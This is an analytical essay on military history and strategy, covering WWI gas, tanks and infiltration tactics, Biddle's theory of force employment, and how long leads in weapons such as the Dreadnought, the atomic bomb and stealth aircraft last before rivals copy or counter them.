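With more men and supplies, the Germans might well have taken Ypres when they first attacked with chlorine gas, but they could not repeat the surprise. Allied armies began issuing protection, and five months later, in late September, the British released their own gas at Loos. The wind changed and blew some of it back into British trenches. The Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015) describes two races that started at Ypres, one to make chemical weapons and the other to protect soldiers from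 them.

Armies kept using gas long after it could no longer open a gap in the line. The main powers produced more than 200,000 tons of chemical agents during the war. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, commanders had expected gas to break the enemy's defences and restore mobile warfare. It did neither, but it became an important weapon within battles.

### Massed tanks at Cambrai, November 1917

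The British first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916, in small numbers, and the surprise soon wore off. The French followed in April 1917 on poor terrain, with bad results. The German high command concluded that tanks were a nuisance it could neutralise with the right tactics. It trained gun crews to fight tanks, built obstacles and introduced a 13 mm anti-tank rifle.

On 20 November 1917, the British attacked at Cambrai, in northern France, with about 1,000 guns and 476 tanks, of which about 380 were fighting vehicles and the rest carried supplies or equipment. The gunners calculated their aim instead of firing ranging shots beforehand, so the Germans had little warning. Errors in the calculations reduced the accuracy of the shelling, but by evening the British had advanced up to five miles. In their offensive at Ypres that year, they had needed more than three months to advance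 about as far.

The tanks could not keep this up. On the first day 179 of them went out of action. German fire knocked out only 65, while 71 broke down and 43 got stuck. German reserves reached the sector, and on 30 November they counterattacked and recovered most of the lost ground. Beckett, Bowman and Connelly (2017), in *The Western Front, 1918*, write that this reversal shocked the British army, which was under considerable strain as the new year began.

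The Allies had many more tanks in 1918, but the tanks wore out just as fast. The table shows how many were available to the French Tenth Army in its counterattack on the Marne and to the British at Amiens, according to 1914-1918-online.

| Day of the attack | French on the Marne, from 18 July | British at Amiens, from 8 August |
|---|---|---|
| First | 346 | 414 |
| Second | 195 | 145 |
| Third | 32 | 85 |
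| Fourth | – | 38 |
| Fifth | – | 6 |

Only 225 of the 346 French tanks crossed the start line on the first day, and the Germans knocked out 102 of them. The historian John Terraine argued from such figures that the number of tanks on the first day mattered far less than the number still running on the days that followed. Tanks sped up an advance while the defender's reserves were still on their way, but most tanks had stopped working by the time the reserves arrived.

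### Infiltration and surprise bombardment, March 1918

The German methods of 1918 differed from earlier ones more in skill than in weapons. In May 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, proposed sending small teams with light machine guns and grenades ahead of the main attack to slip between enemy positions and silence their machine guns. The French and British armies paid little attention at first. The Germans captured a copy of his pamphlet and printed a translation in the summer of 1916. By then Captain Wilhelm Rohr, who had commanded a German assault detachment since August 1915, was using similar tactics.

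Rohr's squads advanced in short bounds while others covered them with fire. They went round strongpoints, leaving them for the troops behind, and aimed to reach the enemy's artillery on the first day. Commanders began sending reserves where the attack was succeeding instead of where it had stalled. Lupfer's *The Dynamics of Doctrine* studies how the German army changed its tactics mid-war, a change in which leadership was crucial.

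Colonel Georg Bruchmüller also changed how the Germans used artillery, replacing bombardments lasting weeks with violent ones lasting a few hours. His guns struck command posts and communications first, then the enemy's artillery, and then the infantry positions. They only had to stun the defenders until the German infantry arrived, not destroy them. Captain Erich Pulkowski worked out how to correct each gun's aim from the weather and from measurements taken behind the front, so hundreds of batteries no longer had to reveal their positions with ranging shots.

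The Germans tried these methods at Riga in September 1917, at Caporetto in Italy the next month and in the counterattack at Cambrai. On 21 March 1918 they opened Operation Michael, which carried them up to 40 miles into the British sector. They used almost no tanks, since Germany fielded only 15 of its own and about 75 captured ones during the war. According to Biddle, they had only a modest advantage in numbers, and the British defences they attacked were shallow.

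The Germans broke the line in Operation Michael but did not win, mainly because they still had no fast way to exploit a gap. Once through the trenches, their infantry walked and horses pulled their guns and supplies, while Allied reserves came by train. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, blames the broken terrain and the lack of any operational goal after the breakthrough. The terrain would have slowed any army on foot. The lack of a goal was a failure of command judgement, and better tactics could not make up for it.

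The offensive also failed to produce a favourable exchange of losses. Germany lost about 240,000 men and the Allies about 255,000. American troops were on their way to replace the Allied losses, but Germany had no comparable source of men. When the second offensive began on 9 April, the British were already getting used to the new tactics and stopped it after an initial advance. The Germans intended the third, against the French, to draw reserves away. By July they had attacked five times and had a longer line to hold with fewer good troops.

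Hermann von Kuhl, a senior German staff officer, later wrote that Michael would have succeeded if 600 tanks had cleared the way. That seems unlikely, because if the tanks had worn out at the same rate as the British tanks at Amiens, about 55 would have been running on the fourth day. The British general Hubert Essame instead asked why the Germans had penetrated so much further without tanks than the Allies later did with them.

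### What Biddle means by the modern system

Biddle offers a general explanation for these results based on force employment. He argues that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal to move in large groups in the open, and that weapons since then have mostly extended the distance at which exposure is fatal. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had arrived at similar ways of reducing their exposure, which he calls the modern system.

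Troops use the ground for cover, which stops bullets, and for concealment, which stops the enemy from seeing them. They spread out so that one shell hits fewer of them. Some fire to keep the enemy's heads down (suppression) while others move. Small groups choose their own routes, because a long line of men advancing at one pace cannot use folds in the ground. Infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft work together so that each protects the others from threats they cannot handle alone.

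At the campaign level, defenders arrange their positions in depth, keep strong reserves behind them, and give up some ground so that the reserves have time to move. Attackers accept weakness in quiet sectors so that they can concentrate forces in another, and they need the tactical methods for those forces to survive long enough to be useful.

Cover and concealment reduce the advantage of better weapons because a weapon can only destroy a target it can find and hit. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) gives the example of a modern 120 mm tank gun, which can destroy a tank behind a mound of loose sand from thousands of metres away. But the gun cannot shoot through enough solid earth to harm a tank dug in below ground level, and thermal sights cannot detect one that is properly concealed there.

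Suppose a skilled unit exposes 10 percent of its vehicles and a careless one exposes 80 percent. Each unit's losses equal that share multiplied by the chance that the enemy hits an exposed vehicle. If a new gun raises that chance from 20 to 60 percent, the skilled unit's losses rise from 2 to 6 percent, which it can probably survive. The careless unit's losses rise from 16 to 48 percent, and it will probably collapse.

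A badly prepared position has therefore become more dangerous over time. It was a serious risk but not always disastrous when the attackers were on foot with light machine guns effective at under 100 metres. The risk was greater against tanks effective at 500 to 1,000 metres. Against tanks that can hit with the first shot at 3,000 metres, supported by helicopters with missiles that reach 5,000 metres, an army in such a position can lose most of its vehicles in minutes.

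Biddle's theory thus predicts that the gap between armies that master the modern system and those that do not will widen as weapons improve. Battles between two armies that have both mastered it should change much less, even when one has better weapons. A larger army likewise gains little from its extra men if it loses them before they can fight.

Biddle argues that some armies have not adopted the system, despite its usefulness, because it is difficult and creates political problems. It depends on junior leaders who make their own decisions, which authoritarian governments may not tolerate. Ethnic or class divisions can destroy the trust it requires, and conscripts who serve for a short time may never learn it. Defence in depth also means letting the enemy onto some of one's own territory, and a small country may have too little land for that.

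### How Biddle and others tested the theory

Biddle's first two cases are battles that rival theories should explain well. A theory based on weapons or numbers predicts that Michael would fail, since the attackers had few tanks and no great superiority in men. It also predicts that Goodwood, a British attack near Caen in Normandy on 18–20 July 1944, would break through, since the British outnumbered the Germans and had a huge advantage in tanks and aircraft. But the British failed to break out. They attacked on a narrow front with exposed armour and poor coordination between tanks and infantry, while the German defences were deep, well hidden and backed by large reserves. Biddle's third case is the 1991 Gulf War, where he argues that Iraqi mistakes made American technology far more destructive.

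The two older cases fit the theory well, but Michael does not show what happens when both sides fully use the modern system, because the British defence was too shallow. The April offensive is more informative on this point, because the British had begun to adjust and the Germans soon stopped gaining ground. Biddle considers and rejects two rival explanations for Goodwood: the superiority of German tanks and the claim that General Montgomery never meant to break out.

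Biddle then turned to statistics, using three datasets on wars, battles and military technology. Measures such as population, military spending and the number of troops did little better than chance at predicting winners. None of the data recorded tactics, so he could test his own theory only indirectly. He used nationality as a rough stand-in for how well an army fought, although it also reflects a country's wealth, allies and morale. He also looked at whether results varied more over time, as they should if better weapons increasingly hurt only the less skilled armies. The older theories failed most of the tests he could apply to them, while the data supported or mostly supported his own theory in most of its tests.

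Researchers built a detailed computer model of 73 Easting, a tank battle of 1991, which made it possible to change one factor at a time. With the historical tactics, the simulated Americans lost two armoured vehicles. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and received warning of the attack, the Americans lost about 48 with the same technology. Making only one of these changes did not save the Iraqis. These results depend on the model's assumptions about sensors, guns and human reactions, but they are the most direct evidence that skill and technology multiply each other's effects.

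Grauer and Horowitz (2012), in *What Determines Military Victory?*, tested the modern system on a wider set of wars and found that armies that fought this way were more likely to win. This makes it less likely that Biddle's result depended on his choice of three battles. But for any such test, researchers have to judge from histories how well an army used cover, reserves and small units, and historians who know who won may describe the winner's tactics more favorably.

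### Objections to the theory

The German army's record raises an obvious objection. In *Transformation*, Owens (2006) reports that military historians agree the army was far more effective than its opponents in tactics and operations in both world wars, but that Allied material superiority and bad German strategy outweighed this. Owens still finds the book valuable because most of its lessons concern how to equip and train forces.

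Biddle can answer that he set out to explain the outcomes of single operations, not of wars. He judges an operation by casualties, ground gained and time taken. This narrower scope protects the theory but limits its use. If force employment explains why Michael broke the line and production explains why Germany lost the war, an army can have the most important kind of military quality and still be defeated.

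Biddle also does not explain why some armies master the modern system and others do not. His list of obstacles is plausible, but it does not predict which armies will overcome them, or when. Germany adopted a French officer's proposal faster than France did, although the two armies faced the same fire and had similar resources. Between near-peers, the speed of learning may be the advantage that matters, but Biddle's theory covers only what happens after an army has learned.

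The book's claim of continuity is more controversial than its emphasis on tactics. In 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a critical roundtable on the book, and Biddle replied. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, call the book a major contribution and find one of its two main themes more straightforward than the other. Biddle holds that tanks, aircraft and precision weapons changed how armies apply the modern system without replacing it. He accepts that sensors and weapons able to reliably find and destroy any target, whatever the terrain, would overturn this view, but when he wrote he saw no sign that they were imminent.

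### How the Allies won in 1918

The French-led counterattack on the Marne on 18 July 1918 began a run of Allied victories. The British attacked at Amiens on 8 August and at the end of September broke through the Hindenburg Line, the main German fortified line in northern France. They were still advancing when Germany signed the armistice on 11 November. Historians disagree about whether what had changed since Cambrai was the Allies' skill or the Germans' strength.

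Allied armies fought better than before. They combined infantry, guns, tanks and aircraft, and they could open an attack without weeks of shelling. At Amiens they surprised the Germans and advanced up to eight miles on the first day. In another change, they stopped after a few days, when the tanks were worn out and German reserves were arriving, and attacked somewhere else. The French general Philippe Pétain had recommended attacks with limited aims in 1917. These gave up the hope of a single decisive breakthrough, but they ended before the defender's railways could bring up reserves in strength, and a series of them forced the Germans to keep moving a shrinking reserve from place to place.

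J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and advocate of armoured warfare, rated tanks so highly that he thought Germany would have won in early 1918 if it had concentrated its factories on field guns and tanks. The daily figures count against this view, because an army with six working tanks on the fifth day must have owed its later victories mainly to guns and infantry. Ludendorff, the general who directed the German war effort, said that tanks became dangerous only after his infantry's discipline had declined. He had a motive to blame his soldiers rather than his own dismissal of the tank, but he may have been partly right, since frightened or exhausted men are less likely to stand and aim at a tank.

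Air superiority changed hands several times between 1915 and 1917, but almost to the end of the war the Germans consistently shot down two to three Allied aircraft for each one they lost, partly because the Allies tended to fight over German-held ground. The Allies outnumbered them about 2:1 at any given time and built 138,685 aircraft to Germany's 47,637, or 2.9 for every German one. Even at three to one, the German exchange ratio only just matched the Allied lead in production.

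American manpower had a similar effect on the ground. About two million American soldiers were in France by the armistice. Between 18 July and the end of the war, the British took about 188,700 prisoners, the French 139,000 and the Americans 43,300, so the Americans captured only about one in nine. Prisoners are an imperfect measure of fighting, but the figures suggest that the experienced armies did most of the fighting. The Americans mattered more because their numbers let the Allies bear losses that Germany could not. The prospect of their arrival had also pushed Ludendorff to attack in the spring, which used up many of his best troops.

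Hunger and shortages weakened Germany further. 1914-1918-online counts the British naval blockade among the decisive factors in the war, and says that the war ended in exhaustion before armies could fully develop their new methods. The blockade's contribution to the army's collapse is hard to measure because Germany's failed offensives, losses and shortages at home all became critical in the same few months.

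Owens reports the view that material and strategy defeated an excellent German army, which fits March 1918 better than August. By late summer the Allies were repeatedly capturing strong positions from that army, which superior numbers had not achieved in 1916 or 1917. But the German army had also weakened since 1916. Better Allied methods made Germany lose men and guns faster, and these losses led to defeat because Germany could not replace them.

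Gas, tanks and infiltration tactics each gave an advantage that a near-peer opponent absorbed. In each case, the defenders used their reserves to contain the first breakthrough, which gave them time to find a complete answer to the new method. The Allied advantage of 1918 came from many improvements used together, and it still held at the armistice. But it had lasted less than four months by then, against an opponent with few reserves left, so nobody can know whether a stronger Germany would have absorbed it too.

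## How long a lead in weapons lasts before rivals copy or counter it

Between near-peers, a lead in weapons usually ends when the rival fields the same weapon or one that does the same job, or develops a countermeasure that makes the weapon less useful. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) notes that a countermeasure only cancels the innovator's benefit. Good air defences can shoot down bombers, but a state that wants to control the air or sea far from home still has to build aircraft or ships.

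Countermeasures tend to arrive sooner than copies. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) describes how air forces responded to radar by flying low, jamming it and dropping chaff, strips of foil that produce false echoes. When defences against ballistic missiles appeared, designers added decoys and put several warheads on each missile. Lin thinks the side under threat has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what it will face. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* puts the learning cycle for drone technology in Ukraine at six weeks.

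When rivals copy a weapon, they can do more than restore the balance that existed before it appeared. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War once both sides had it, along with barbed wire.

### The length of five leads

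The table measures each lead from the weapon's entry into service (for the atomic bomb, its first test) to a rival's first effective response.

| Lead | Start | End | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Fokker fighters | July 1915 | Spring 1916 | Under a year | Allied fighters that did the same job with a different design, and escorts |
| German Albatros fighters | September 1916 | Summer 1917 | Under a year | Better Allied fighters |
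| HMS Dreadnought | December 1906 | October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Imitation by Germany |
| American atomic monopoly | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Imitation by the Soviet Union, with help from spies |
| American stealth aircraft with precision weapons | October 1983 | Autumn 2017 | About 34 years | Partial imitation by China, alongside countermeasures |

The German Fokker monoplane had a gear that timed its machine gun to fire between the propeller blades, so the pilot could aim by pointing the aircraft. The Allies countered it with fighters that did not need the gear. The French Nieuport 11 carried its gun above the upper wing, and the British DH.2 had its propeller behind the pilot. The British also began escorting their reconnaissance aircraft. In the autumn of 1916 the Germans regained the lead with the Albatros, which had two synchronised guns and a stronger engine.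 British squadrons lost about 245 aircraft in April 1917 but kept photographing German positions and directing artillery for the offensive at Arras. By the summer, new British fighters had ended that lead too.

HMS Dreadnought had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and was faster. Germany was badly placed to copy it. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, opposed bigger ships because of their cost, and his policies obstructed German research on turbines. Yet the German navy commissioned its first dreadnought, the Nassau, less than three years after the British ship. The Nassau had smaller guns and old-fashioned piston engines, and German battleships did not have turbines until 1912. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany took three to five years to copy the Dreadnought. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British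 shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets. Britain kept control of the North Sea mainly because it had more ships, with 28 dreadnought battleships in the battle to Germany's 16.

The leads in the table seem to grow longer over time, but five famous cases are too few to establish a trend. The two shortest leads also come from the middle of a war, when rivals have the strongest reasons to hurry.

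### Why the atomic monopoly did not settle the Cold War

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American lead during those four years did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, supporting a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockading West Berlin for almost eleven months. This lead was the strongest modern candidate for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination.

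The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together.

Delivering atomic bombs would also have been difficult. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29 bombers adapted to carry them, all with one unit in New Mexico. These aircraft would have had to fly from overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The B-29s that the United States sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade had not been adapted. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to practice an attack on Dayton, Ohio. He later recalled that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

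During 1948, American war plans grew from 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities to 133 bombs on 70 cities. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the larger attack, if every part of it worked, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently defeated Germany despite losing about ten times as many people.

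Some people at the time thought the West could still use its lead. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued more than once that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. His proposal could work only if the United States had enough bombs to make the threat serious and Stalin would rather give in than fight.

A determined American government could probably have built the required number of bombs. Production was slow after the war partly because the reactors had technical problems and many wartime scientists had gone home. The American stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to more than 1,000 by 1953, which shows that production could be much faster once the government gave it priority.

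It is harder to believe that Stalin would have given in. Japan surrendered after two bombs, but by then it had lost most of its navy, American bombers had burned its cities, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Stalin had a large army in the middle of Europe, while the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Even if he had promised not to build a bomb, checking would have meant inspecting a huge and secretive country. NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman in April 1950, rejected a preventive war partly on the judgment that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government capitulate.

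American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came that August. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely. Soviet engineers had also copied the B-29 from aircraft that landed in Siberia during the war, and their version first flew in 1947.

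The monopoly therefore ended before the Americans could make much use of it. Their plan called for 133 bombs, which they can have had for only a few months before the Soviet test, and the Harmon committee thought 133 were too few. By 1953 their lead in numbers was far larger, but an attack now risked atomic retaliation, at least against Western Europe.

### Offset strategies and the lead in precision weapons

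Throughout the Cold War the United States looked for better weapons to make up for Soviet numbers, an approach the Pentagon later called an offset strategy. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons instead of matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier. This strategy became less credible as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal, which was comparable to the American one by the early 1970s.

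The Second Offset, a strategy that began in the 1970s, relied on precision-guided weapons, better sensors and computer networks to direct them. It also included stealth, which means shaping and coating aircraft so that radar can detect them only at short range. The first stealth aircraft, the F-117, became operational in October 1983. Lin considers the 1991 Gulf War proof that the strategy worked, because Coalition ground forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours with few casualties.

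The Soviet Union never matched this technology, and CNAS (2019), an American think tank, credits it with giving the United States a decisive military advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades. This long lead decided wars only against much weaker states. The Soviet Union, the near-peer the Second Offset was meant for, collapsed at the end of 1991 without fighting the United States, so nobody knows how the Second Offset would have worked against it.

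American commanders expected the lead to grow. General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the air force, predicted in 1996 that early in the next century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, whose book Lin reviews, argues that extra sensors cannot guarantee this, because some of the data will be false, perhaps planted by the enemy, and the work of combining it can grow faster than computing power.

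### How money and organisation affect the spread of weapons

In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the unit price and on whether the technology has commercial uses. The organisational change is large if the innovation alters what a military considers its main task or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

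An expensive weapon that fits existing habits should favour rich, established powers, while a cheap one that requires a new kind of organisation gives newcomers a better chance. If a weapon is expensive and also requires reorganisation, few states will adopt it, and those that do may have a long lead. Horowitz expects military uses of artificial intelligence to spread faster if they come from commercial research than if they need dedicated military research, as stealth did.

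His example of the aircraft carrier shows that the inventor of a weapon may not benefit from it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that could spot for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies did not need to catch up with British skill in using carriers, because they found a better use for them as mobile airfields, which transformed war at sea.

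The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker. Horowitz tested it on the spread of suicide bombing among 233 terrorist groups, because the tactic is cheap but disrupts how a group works. He found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object to how he measured age. He counted the years from a group's founding to 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 was counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have done so with that tactic in mind. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of the strength of each group's reason to use the tactic, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

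Horowitz replied that Gilli and Gilli's measure, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, had little to do with the police stations and bases that suicide bombers attack. Both sides' objections seem reasonable, and Gilli and Gilli also accept that organisational problems slow the spread of military innovations such as drones. In any case, the spread of a tactic among terrorist groups is weak evidence of how quickly a state can copy a fighter aircraft.

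### Why complex weapons may be hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli also dispute a broader assumption, shared by Horowitz and many other scholars, that a rich state can copy military hardware fairly easily. They argue that this was true in 1906 but is much less true now, because weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 has 5.6 million.

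As a machine gains components, the number of ways they can interfere with one another grows much faster. A machine with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 components make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

Copying a weapon saves time and money only if the imitator already has suitable laboratories, factories and skilled workers, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. In the early twentieth century, a car manufacturer could start making aircraft engines with much the same tools. But modern fighters require a precision that civilian industry seldom needs. On the F-117, for example, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface spoiled the aircraft's stealth.

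The imitator also needs the innovator's know-how, much of which engineers learned by experience and cannot fully write down. Even the United States failed repeatedly to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the staff who knew the process had left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. In 2017 the U.S. Air Force estimated that it would cost $10 billion just to restart production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had stopped six years earlier.

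Soviet submarines are a less convincing example, because the Soviet Union was able to overcome part of the barrier to copying by buying foreign equipment. A spy ring gave it information about how to make quiet American propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union secretly bought more accurate ones from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

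China is the main test of the theory because it had so many advantages. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, bought Russian aircraft and engines, and spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Even so, its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22. As of 2019 it lacked engines suitable for supercruise, which is sustained supersonic flight without afterburners, and its shape was less stealthy from the sides and rear. Gilli and Gilli say the J-20 was only 14 to 20 percent cheaper than the F-22, although the prices they quote imply 16 to 30 percent.

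Comparing Germany in 1906 with China in the late 1990s is not quite fair, because German industry already led in some of the necessary technologies. Gilli and Gilli themselves credit the steelmaker Krupp, whose 6-inch armour was about as good as 8-inch British plate. China's only experience of building combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed may therefore be due to where each country started rather than the era. The Soviet atomic bomb is also hard to explain if complexity alone determines how long copying takes.

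Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence* (2019). In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli defended their case by arguing that modern fighters allow little room for error. They wrote that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. That matters less for the J-20, which has two engines.

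### What Chinese aircraft and missiles in 2025 and 2026 imply

Since 2019 China has overcome its shortage of stealth fighters. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) reports that it had built more than 320 J-20s by early 2025 and was adding 120 a year. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) estimates that it had about 500 by December 2026, compared with the 187 F-22s the United States built. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35A, entered service in mid-2025, and *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (El Español, 2026) reports that China is already giving it stronger engines and better sensors. The naval version, the J-35, has taken off from the carrier Fujian by electromagnetic catapult.

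Engines are still a weakness. China designed the WS-15 engine to let the J-20 supercruise, and a prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified the older WS-10 on the upgraded J-20As that flew at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026. He suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. A commentator on state television, quoted by Li (2026) in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, claims that Chinese engines already allow supersonic cruising. In its 2025 report on China, the Pentagon expects gradual progress on engines, according to FlightGlobal's summary.

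Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that engines would take a long time, but inferior copies can still end a lead if there are enough of them. With 187 F-22s against 500 J-20s, each F-22 would have to be about seven times as effective as a J-20 to break even under Lanchester's square law, or 2.7 times under the linear law. This comparison is too pessimistic for the United States because it leaves out the F-35. Lockheed Martin has built more than 1,000 F-35s for American and allied forces. Balestrieri also rates Chinese pilots below American ones, and China has not fought a war since 1979.

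China has caught up sooner in missiles. McCabe puts the range of China's PL-15 air-to-air missile at 180 to 200 kilometres, compared with 161 kilometres for the latest version of the American AMRAAM. The newer American AIM-260 has a range of about 200 kilometres.

China is also using countermeasures against American stealth. The analyst Ecklebe, quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), says Chinese experts consider stealth a real American advantage but one they can counter. China has therefore invested in layered air defences and special sensors, as well as its own stealth aircraft. Ecklebe thinks this approach puts too much faith in technology, because American success with stealth also depended on tactics and planning.

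Missiles aimed at airfields may be a better counter to the F-22, since stealth does not protect a parked aircraft. McCabe reports that China has about 550 DF-26 missiles, which can reach Guam, and that the United States has few bases near China, most of them lightly defended and without hardened shelters. Erickson (2025) reports that the Pentagon now considers a conventionally armed version of the longer-range DF-27 to be in service. These missiles reduce the value of the F-22 even if China never builds an aircraft as good.

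Horowitz's theory explains some of this pattern. China could afford stealth, and there is little sign that new fighters threatened anyone important in its air force. The theory does not explain why the engine took so long after China had spent billions on it. That delay fits Gilli and Gilli's account better, but their account applies to copies that match the original. It is much less useful for estimating how long the United States can expect to benefit from its lead in a war over Taiwan, where China needs only enough aircraft and missiles to stop American forces from operating effectively.

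### When a lead is long enough to matter

A lead in weapons can settle a war or a rivalry only if its holder has time to build enough of the weapon and win with it before rivals copy it or find an effective counter. A state that knows its lead will be short can secretly build large numbers of the weapon before using it, which leaves more time to win before the lead ends, but it gives up the smaller gains it could have made by using the weapon sooner.

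Britain had a lead of about 34 months before Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, but it was at peace and did not use the time to attack. Germany was at war when it introduced the Fokker monoplane, but it built only about 400, too few to affect the fighting on the ground very much. The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, but most of that time passed before the United States had the 133 bombs its planners wanted. The United States led in stealth for decades, but it stopped building the F-22 at 187 aircraft, when no near-peer seemed likely to challenge it soon.

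## Quick victories over strong opponents and what produced them

A short war gives the loser little time to copy or counter the winner's weapons, so quick victories are the best evidence that quality can win a war. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Israel beat Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days in 1967. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks.

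Only Austria and France were near-peers of the states that beat them. The Arab states in 1967 had more tanks and aircraft than Israel, many of them modern Soviet types, but their armies were much less competent. Iraq in 1991 was behind in both weapons and skill.

### Prussia against Austria, 1866

In 1866, Prussia fought to push Austria out of German politics. Austria looked at least as strong as Prussia, and Daves (1988) writes in *The Battle of Koniggratz, 1866, The Evolution of Operational Art* that its army was reputed to be the strongest in Central Europe. According to Weapons and Warfare, about 220,000 men fought on each side at Königgrätz, the deciding battle, in Bohemia. Austria also needed an army in the south against Italy. That army won at Custoza on 24 June, but its losses were too heavy for it to send help north at once.

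Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a rifle loaded at the breech instead of down the barrel. They could fire about five shots a minute and reload lying down, while an Austrian with a muzzle-loader fired perhaps two and usually had to stand to reload. Prussia had adopted the needle gun in the 1840s, but over the next twenty years its rivals saw no reason to copy it because its range was short and they expected soldiers to waste ammunition.

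Austrian infantry tactics made the Prussian needle gun especially effective. After losing to French bayonet charges in Italy in 1859, Austrian commanders trained their infantry to charge in dense columns. The method worked against Denmark in 1864 but, according to *The Austrian Army in the War of 1859*, failed badly against the Prussians in 1866. The Austrians won at Trautenau on 27 June but lost about 4,800 men to Prussia's 1,300. Their artillery, however, was considerably better than Prussia's.

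Austria began mobilising on 21 April, three weeks before Prussia ordered full mobilisation. Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, made up the time by railway. He had five main lines to the frontier, and Daves reports that he estimated Prussia could do in two weeks what would take Austria six or seven. Because the lines ended far apart, the Prussian armies stood on an arc 276 miles long. Moltke planned to march them into Bohemia separately and bring them together only for the battle.

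This gave the Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, a chance to attack one army before the others could help it. But Showalter, in *Austro-Prussian War*, writes that the Austrians had no prepared plan for a war with Prussia and that Benedek was unwilling to move in any direction while the Prussians gathered. After heavy losses in the first encounters, he took up a position near Königgrätz with the river Elbe behind him.

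On the morning of 3 July two of the three Prussian armies attacked Benedek and made little progress. He had more men on the field until early afternoon, but he neither launched a general attack nor withdrew. Some of his subordinates left their places on the right to attack the Prussians opposite, so part of his army was facing the wrong way when the third Prussian army arrived on that side. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, puts the losses at nearly 9,000 Prussians and about 31,000 Austrians and allies. Other estimates of the Austrian total exceed 40,000.

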